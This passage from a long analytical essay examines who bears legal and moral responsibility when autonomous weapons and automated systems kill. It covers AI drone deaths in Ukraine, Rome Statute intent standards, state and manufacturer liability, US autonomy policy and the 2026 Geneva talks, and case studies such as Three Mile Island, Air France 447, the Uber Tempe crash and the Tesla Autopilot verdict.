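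The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the city and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation. Operators had sent the drone to that gas station, and its software then chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

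The wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that sells for a few hundred dollars, but no antenna for remote control. The computer was not encrypted, so investigators could read its terrain images for navigation and the code listing which kinds of object it would attack. Air-defence officials told the New York Times that none of the half-dozen or so drones in the group had emitted radio traffic. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the computers and missing antennas first led commanders to suspect that the drones were autonomous, and later forensic work confirmed it. The targeting code is stronger evidence than the missing antennas, which alone would not have settled the matter because both armies also steer drones through fibre-optic cables.

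Ukrainian officials supplied much of this evidence, and Ukraine is a party to the war. But Nvidia, which had no reason to welcome the finding, confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products. Investigators cannot tell from the wreckage who launched the drone, what orders they had or what they knew about its error rate. A criminal court would need to know all three.

### The person who launches the weapon

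The Rome Statute established the International Criminal Court, which can try war crimes committed in Ukraine even though Russia is not a member. Unless another provision sets a different standard, Article 30 of the treaty requires a prosecutor to prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The Court's judges have interpreted the second test as requiring virtual certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough.

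Autonomy makes it harder to prove that the person who launched a weapon intended, or was virtually certain of, what it then did, although it is no harder to prove that the person meant to launch it.

The deaths near Bakhmut were probably not crimes, because with or without a machine's help, soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers who are still fighting. That would change if the two men were wounded or trying to surrender, like the soldiers in Sparrow's example. Kokhanovskyy said of the drone that "everything it sees will be killed". If that is accurate, a person who launched it knowing that civilians or surrendering soldiers were in the area was virtually certain that it would attack them, which would satisfy Article 30. If the person only thought that such people might be there, he took a risk, and a prosecutor in The Hague would probably fail.

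The operators in Zaporizhzhia chose the gas station as their target, but the drone never reached it, so they apparently did not intend to kill the three people who died. Intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime even if the attackers did not mean to kill anyone. A gas station can be a lawful target if it supplies an army and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The case against the operators would therefore depend mainly on why they chose this station and what they knew about its use, and the drone's software had no part in that choice.

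The deaths are also a poor test of whether target selection creates a gap in responsibility, because they seem to have resulted from a navigation failure, which can also cause a cruise missile with a fixed aim point to hit an apartment building. A harder case would be a drone that misidentified a water tank on a school roof as a propane tank and struck it. Its operators would have intended to destroy fuel, so they would probably not be guilty of any crime under Article 30.

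The law treats honest human mistakes in much the same way. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger officer recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. His snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He could be accountable for the mistake without being a war criminal. Critics of autonomous weapons worry that many more deaths could come to look like honest mistakes.

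Suppose a drone has a 5 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object on each flight. That is far below virtual certainty for a single launch, but an officer who orders 100 launches can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one will go wrong, if the errors are independent. Article 30 does not specify whether a court should consider each launch or the whole campaign. The dispute over the brewery's bursting bottles raised the same question, but here a prison sentence is at stake. If the court considers each launch separately, an officer could be practically certain that a month of launches will kill civilians by mistake, yet never have the required knowledge about any one of them.

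Other courts accept less than virtual certainty. When the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, it held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. National courts can also punish manslaughter or dereliction of duty. An officer who knew the drone's error rate and sent it over a crowded street would be much more likely to be convicted in those courts than at the International Criminal Court. Part of the legal gap therefore comes from the standard in one treaty, which states could lower.

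### After the link is cut

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that the problem is deeper because humanitarian law treats each attack as the result of a distinct human decision, but in a drone swarm the choice of target emerges from many sensors and machines interacting. Machine learning systems may also act in ways their designers didn't foresee, so nobody can assess an attack in advance as the law requires.

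Jamming makes it harder to hold anyone liable, because once a drone loses contact, only what people did before the launch can count. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that nobody has seen the target at that stage. The software can recognise a category of target, but the operators haven't shown it the actual object. Nobody can verify afterwards what the drone detected, either. He concludes that a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if his weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it.

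Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, defended the opposing position in 2013. He argued that those who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for the results and for the precautions they took beforehand, because a person still has to decide how to program it and where and when to send it. US government policy rests on a similar assumption. The Pentagon's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, as reproduced by AGORA, requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war.

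The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because "responsible" can mean either bound by the law or open to criminal conviction. Schmitt is right that the people who launch a weapon remain bound by the law, and they can't escape a duty to take precautions by choosing a machine that prevents them from taking any. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz is also right that under Article 30 a court often can't convict them for the deaths the weapon causes.

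But he puts too much weight on the missing link. A gunner can't call back a shell either, and nobody thinks this excuses him. A better measure is how much the person launching the weapon leaves undecided about what it will hit. A gunner aims at a point and the shell lands near it within a minute or so. Someone who tells a drone to find any vehicle within ten square kilometres over the next hour knows far less about what it will hit. As more is left undecided, it becomes harder to prove that he intended the result but easier to argue that he should not have launched the weapon at all.

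The Zaporizhzhia investigation also counts against the claim that verification is impossible. Investigators recovered the list of targets from a drone that had no communications link to anyone. To establish what a drone mistook for a propane tank, they would also need a recording of its last seconds of flight. Encryption could make that evidence unreadable, and a bigger explosion could destroy it, but armies could reduce these problems by requiring each weapon to keep a record that investigators can read.

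Castellanos-Jankiewicz claims, more radically, that the individual soldier making a deliberate choice is becoming an "obsolete legal fiction" because people and machines now wage war so closely together. He cites remote drone warfare, which diluted each pilot's contribution to a decision, and a 2019 US Army report on neural and sensory enhancements that may be feasible by mid-century. Diluted contributions are a version of Thompson's problem of many hands, which courts and inquiries can address by tracing who did what. Future enhancements have little to do with either attack in Ukraine, where someone chose a gas station and someone switched on "Terminator mode".

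### The commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes they failed to prevent. A prosecutor must prove that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because he failed to control them properly. The prosecutor must also prove that the commander knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation.

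Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander can be liable for crimes that the commander "should have known" about, but only if subordinates committed them. A drone can't commit a crime, and its operators haven't committed one if they lacked the intent that Article 30 requires. A prosecutor must therefore prove a subordinate's intent before using the easier "should have known" standard against a commander, even one who never asked for the weapon's test results.

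A commander who ordered the attack may still be liable directly. Suppose he has read reports that a type of drone always attacks ambulances. He hides the reports from his operators and orders them to launch one of the drones near a hospital. The operators are innocent, but the Rome Statute lets a court convict someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person isn't guilty, and this commander knew what would happen. If the reports show only that the drone sometimes attacks ambulances, the prosecutor again has to prove virtual certainty.

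Lawmakers could remove the difficulty by making it a crime for a commander to deploy a weapon that he should have known could not distinguish civilians from soldiers. That would punish his own negligence without requiring a guilty subordinate, and it would fit Simpson and Müller's argument that people who arm an incompetent agent are negligent.

### The state

A claim against a state doesn't require a guilty individual. The claimant has to prove that the conduct was the state's and that it breached an international obligation. The first is simple to prove, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. Russia could not avoid responsibility for the Zaporizhzhia drone by saying that the software chose the target.

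The second step is harder. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which Russia and Ukraine both belong, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that receives no signals, so the claimant would have to argue that the breach came earlier, when the army chose a weapon it couldn't recall for use beside an apartment building. That requires evidence about the alternatives and the drone's performance in trials, and the accused state holds most of that evidence.

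Test results would be even less useful for weapons that keep learning in combat. In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej warns that an enemy could use camouflage and deception to distort what they learn. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have already propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. As Areej notes, the weapons in the two Ukrainian attacks were not adapting to battlefield data, so neither side can yet plead that its drone had changed since testing.

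Victims with a strong claim still need a court that can hear it. Russia left the European human rights system in 2022, the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form, and foreign courts generally treat states as immune for acts of war. For the families in Zaporizhzhia, the main obstacle is therefore an accountability vacuum, which they would face even if a pilot had steered the drone. Proposals for "war torts", which would make states pay for serious harm without proof of a crime, would address part of this problem.

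### The manufacturer

Someone who sues a manufacturer generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A single wrong target doesn't prove that targeting software is defective, so the claimant would need to know how often the software fails and how often a reasonably safe design would. With a neural network, it may also be hard to tell whether the fault came from the training data, the camera or an unfamiliar building.

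The law often protects arms makers before a court reaches these questions. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Some of the victims' families sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims. It reasoned that in combat there is no duty of reasonable care towards the people the military directs force against, and that contractors shouldn't owe one either. The same reasoning would apply if the weapon had selected its own target.

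Criminal charges against a manufacturer would face other obstacles. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, and it can convict someone for supplying the means of a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. The case against Nvidia would be especially weak. The company told Tom's Hardware that its Jetson modules are consumer products, that it doesn't sell them in Russia and that it can't track them after sale. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone may also have worked perfectly. The people who trained the drone to attack propane tanks, and those who judged it ready for use in a city, had much more control over what it did than Nvidia had.

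Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the companies that build these systems to be liable, and complains that the text under discussion in Geneva gives them no responsibility. His case is strong for a company that designs and trains a weapon, since it can measure the error rate and decide whether to sell, but weak for the maker of a general-purpose computer. Kokhanovskyy, who told New Scientist "we just launch it", may be in a different position from both. If his staff took part in the launch, a court could examine their conduct as it would a soldier's.

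### The American standard of human judgment

The Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the directive requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

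This standard doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase never appeared in the 2012 directive either. That directive required a demanding review by senior officials before anyone developed an autonomous weapon, unless the weapon was exempt. In 2018 the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that human judgment means people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than controlling it manually. A commander who chose an area, checked it for civilians and released a tested drone for ten minutes could meet this standard. It's less clear that the Bakhmut test would meet it, if the drones really attacked everything they saw.

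The directive is an internal policy, so a US officer who ignores it may face discipline, but breaking it is not in itself a war crime and doesn't give victims a right to compensation. It is more useful for showing who had to approve a weapon and what they should have known.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The memorandum's statement that commanders and heads of agencies "remain responsible and accountable" concerns their duties to protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not deaths in war. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a rapid revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just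 Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public.

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a Pentagon targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions while a human monitors it. It says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That describes current practice, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't require the department to maintain.

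### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for their seventh review conference. Before the meeting, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz called the text a good start, but objected that it left a gap for weapons that operate where nobody can observe them.

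Early on 21 November, the members gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The Turkish outlet Anews reports that the group will continue developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference settled on "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026.

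The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, regretted the outcome. It wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the Geneva conference start the negotiations, as Khaama Press reports, and around 100 countries supported binding rules. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so one objection can block a proposal.

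The United States and Russia both opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, describes Russia as the leader of the opposition. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction, but said the Americans, though reluctant to accept a binding treaty, had looked for a statement that everyone could accept. The article includes European and NATO states among those willing to consider a new protocol, but lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Opponents of new rules argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

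That argument has some force for the state's own duties, since existing law already forbids an army to use a weapon that it cannot direct at a military target. It has less force for individuals, because Article 30 prevents the International Criminal Court from punishing many reckless launches. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could help if states also made breaking it a crime. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the accused knowingly used a prohibited weapon, not that he intended any particular death. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines similarly obliges its members to punish prohibited acts by people under their jurisdiction.

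Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has suggested the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. A treaty negotiated there would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States could stay out.

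## Accidents in which the nearest human took the blame

Courts have barely begun to deal with autonomous weapons, but reactors, airliners and cars have partly run themselves for decades. We can use investigators' reports, newspaper stories and verdicts from their accidents to check whether people in the position of the lieutenant at the ten-second battery take the blame, and whether they deserve any of it.

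### Elish's comparison of records and headlines

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its metaphor from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator with limited control, like the lieutenant, can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the system, because people go on believing that the technology is sound and the person was at fault. Elish thinks this can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

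She uses official reports and histories to work out how much control the operators had and how much designers, managers and regulators had. She then compares this with what newspapers and broadcasters told the public, mostly soon after the accident. If the coverage focuses on the operator while the record shows that many people had some control, she concludes that the operator has become a moral crumple zone.

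Elish studies how people perceive blame, particularly in the United States. She leaves legal liability aside, though she suspects that these perceptions influence official reports and the law. She doesn't claim to have found new causes for any accident.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed.

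A relief valve then opened to let off pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained out of the reactor. The backup pumps couldn't deliver water because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

The operators did not notice either fault at first. A light on the control panel showed only that the relief valve had received an electrical signal to close, and they took this to mean that it had closed. No instrument directly measured the level of cooling water in the reactor, so they had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. They concluded that the reactor held too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of it melted.

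Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". In May an Associated Press story about the regulator's report had the headline "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident". Elish points out that the story didn't mention the poor design of control rooms until the end, but its first paragraph said that the operators had made the accident worse because they couldn't tell what was happening in the reactor. Someone who read only the headline would blame the operators far more than someone who also read the first paragraph.

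President Carter's commission, under the mathematician John Kemeny, stated that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish quotes this as a sign that even a report which found systemic problems still contrasted fallible people with good equipment. But the commission's "human failures" extended beyond the operators. The same passage also criticises the plant's managers and the federal regulator, and the commission recommended better control rooms. The criminal case that followed was against the operating company, which pleaded guilty in 1984 to using inaccurate methods to test for leaks before the accident.

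### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. Without their readings the autopilot switched off, and the aircraft entered a mode in which the computer no longer prevented the pilots from making dangerous manoeuvres.

One of the two junior pilots at the controls wrongly pulled the nose up, which led to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. A pilot recovers from a stall by pushing the nose down. The other pilot tried to take over, but the two control sticks on an Airbus aren't linked, so neither man could feel what the other was doing. At one point, one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

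The stall warning made things worse. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and a synthetic voice called out "STALL". The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

France's air accident investigators, the BEA, attributed the crash to a combination of the frozen sensors, the way the aircraft's systems gave feedback, and the crew's training and responses. Elish found that American coverage concentrated on the crew. CNN's 2012 headline said that the pilots had "failed to react swiftly". CNN reported only in the second half of the story that Airbus had known about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors, but that this aircraft still had the old ones. In 1986, by contrast, a newspaper had quoted an expert who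 promised that the computers on an earlier Airbus would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. She also cites the American rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. The rule shows how a legal duty can stay the same while a computer takes over most of the flying, though it didn't apply to a French airline's flight over the Atlantic.

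The French courts took 17 years to convict anyone, and the defendants were the companies, not the pilots. In 2023 a Paris court first acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. According to Jowhar's *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*, the judge listed several negligent acts by both companies but ruled that a "probable" link to the crash was not enough to convict them.

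On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal of Air France and Airbus and convicted both of manslaughter. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the court found them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots had acted. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reports that prosecutors had focused on poor training and the companies' failure to follow up earlier incidents. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and the two fines total about €2,000 for each person who died. Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court, so the conviction may not be final.

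The pilots did hold the aircraft in a stall, so "solely" is hard to accept as a description of the causes. It makes more sense as a judgment that their mistakes were a foreseeable result of the companies' negligence and so didn't excuse that negligence.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

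The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
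| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
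| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The software never identified Herzberg as crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't project her path. The design also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had chosen to suppress emergency braking for a second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software gave the driver no alert. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision when the second ended, the software wouldn't brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard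 system avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow significantly.

Vasquez's own conduct was poor. She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. A video service's records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data contradicted this. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, which it concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce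 its force.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. By law the NTSB doesn't assign fault, and nobody may use its report as evidence in a suit for damages, but readers can easily mistake this ranking for a finding of guilt.

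The report contains strong evidence against Uber. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. In the checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against phones and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew that drivers were doing what Vasquez did, and it still removed the second person who might have stopped her.

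Only Vasquez, the driver, was criminally charged. Elish records that Tempe's police chief told a reporter early on that Uber was probably not at fault, but left open charges against the driver. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, an Arizona prosecutor concluded there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, on terms it didn't disclose.

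### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The fictional lieutenant has real counterparts. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can classify incoming objects and fire at them automatically or with an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles brought down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, so the crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, a Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18 Hornet.

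A British board of inquiry into the Tornado reported in 2004 that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system. It criticised the software's broad criteria for recognising such missiles, and noted that the battery lacked some of its communications equipment. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed.

In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation. It observed that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq had launched nine ballistic missile attacks. Crews trained for heavy missile attacks were therefore working with many friendly aircraft overhead.

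These operators had little time and little independent information, so under Elish's theory we would expect them to have taken the blame. Yet both inquiries paid more attention to software, training and communications than to the crews. One reason may be that the crew that shot down the Tornado had done what the army taught them, so blaming them would have meant blaming the training too. The Patriot deaths, which Elish doesn't discuss, suggest that people with limited control are exposed to blame but don't always receive it.

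### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. According to the finance site Parameter, he was travelling at about 62 mph when he bent down for his phone. The car went through an intersection and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

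McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and the case against Tesla went to trial in Miami. Tesla argued that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that his foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's cruise control. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). According to Autoblog's summary in *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the finding against Tesla was that its design and rollout of Autopilot had helped to make drivers inattentive.

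The jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies that the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant's own conduct, bringing the total to almost $243 million.

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). It asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and Electrek (2026) reported in February 2026 that she had refused. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the regional federal appeals court. A manufacturers' association supported it in August, arguing that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to stop reckless drivers (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs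 replied that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's latest argument, that McGee's recklessness and not a defect in the car had caused the crash.

The verdict is good evidence that a jury can blame a careless driver and still hold the manufacturer responsible, but it is little evidence of how often juries do so. Two California juries had found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023, and Fortune notes that many similar claims had been dismissed or settled before trial.

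### How far the cases support Elish

Elish chose Three Mile Island and Air France 447 to illustrate an idea she calls a "provocation". Her evidence about the press is a few headlines and stories for each accident. This is enough to show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are. To find that out, someone would have to choose a set of accidents without knowing who got the blame, then follow the coverage of each over several years.

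Elish includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When technicians typed quickly, a software error could make them think that the machine had delivered no dose, so they gave another. The New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because the harm came to light slowly, they couldn't have known that anything was wrong, and the machine had clearly failed to do what its designers intended. She argues that moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden and public accident in which the equipment behaved as designed.

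The Tempe crash fits that description well. It was sudden, television stations repeatedly showed video of the driver looking down, and the software held back the brakes because Uber had designed it to. The Patriot deaths were also sudden and public, but the operators escaped most of the official blame, so her conditions don't reliably predict whether the operator will be blamed.

Elish stretches the concept when she applies it to Google's self-driving cars. Google reported that human drivers were at fault in all but one of its cars' accidents between 2015 and 2017, many of which were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have braked or hesitated in ways that other drivers didn't expect. The pattern is not limited to Google. The NTSB found that another vehicle had hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of 37 crashes and incidents. But drivers also run into the back of cars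 driven by humans. Without evidence that the automated cars drove oddly, there is no reason to think that anyone blamed the wrong person.

Her concept is about public perception, and legal outcomes were often different. The press at first blamed the crew of Air France 447, but an appeals court eventually convicted the companies. The pilots were dead and couldn't stand trial, so the case doesn't show whether prosecutors would have preferred to charge them. In Tempe, the driver was alive and had broken an obvious rule, and prosecutors charged only her.

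### Scapegoats and people partly at fault

A person can be both partly at fault and a scapegoat. She is at fault if she broke a duty that she could reasonably have kept. She is a scapegoat if she receives more blame than she deserves for it, or if others use her fault to avoid questions about their own.

The psychologist James Reason popularised a "substitution test" that helps to tell the difference. The test is whether other competent people with the same training and information would probably have done the same thing. If so, replacing the operator wouldn't have prevented the accident. The operators at Three Mile Island do well on this test. When a relief valve stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, the operators there also cut off the emergency water too soon. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. Engineers at the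 manufacturer recognised the danger, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

The result is less favourable to the pilots of Air France 447. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and landed safely, so recovery was possible. Those incidents also count against the companies, which had warning of the problem and time to fix the sensors or train their pilots.

Whether Vasquez was at fault in Tempe depends on how we describe her job. Most competent drivers would have been watching the road during those six seconds, and by that standard she was at fault. But her job was also to watch a mostly reliable machine alone for hours, on a route she had already completed 73 times, and probably nobody could do that without ever losing attention. Experiments on monitoring help to explain why. Uber is to blame for relying on something that nobody could be expected to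 do. Vasquez is still to blame for playing the television programme, because she could have kept her phone switched off however hard it was to stay attentive.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as the result of how people, machines and organisations interact. They advise investigators to assume in general that operators acted in good faith on the information they had, rather than begin with individual fault. This assumption is a sensible way to start an investigation because it directs attention to causes that will remain after the operator has gone. It doesn't settle who is to blame, because some operators turn out not to have acted in good faith. Kroll and colleagues also argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and failed to act on them. If so, a systemic explanation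 will often identify particular managers who had the knowledge and control that the operator lacked.

One person's moral blame doesn't shrink because someone else is also to blame. If two people push a stranger off a bridge, neither is only half to blame for the death. A jury's percentages can obscure this because they must add up to 100, so McGee's share could rise only if Tesla's fell. Uber's managers could be seriously to blame for how they ran their tests without Vasquez being any less to blame for ignoring the road. Her conviction was less unfair than the prosecutor's decision to clear the company before the main investigation had finished.

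### Corrections that nobody counts

Accident records leave out the accidents that overseers prevented. If a driver brakes in time, or a pilot notices a bad reading and ignores it, the journey counts as a success for the machine. An overseer can therefore take the blame when she fails to correct the machine and get no credit when she succeeds.

The NTSB report shows some of this work. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, which the software wasn't designed to expect. In an earlier incident, a driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The records count this as a crash, though the driver may have prevented a worse one. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death, but that number doesn't measure how safe the software was on its own, because there was always a person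 ready to step in. Kroll and colleagues make the related point that organisations tend to undervalue maintenance and leave it out of their estimates of risk.

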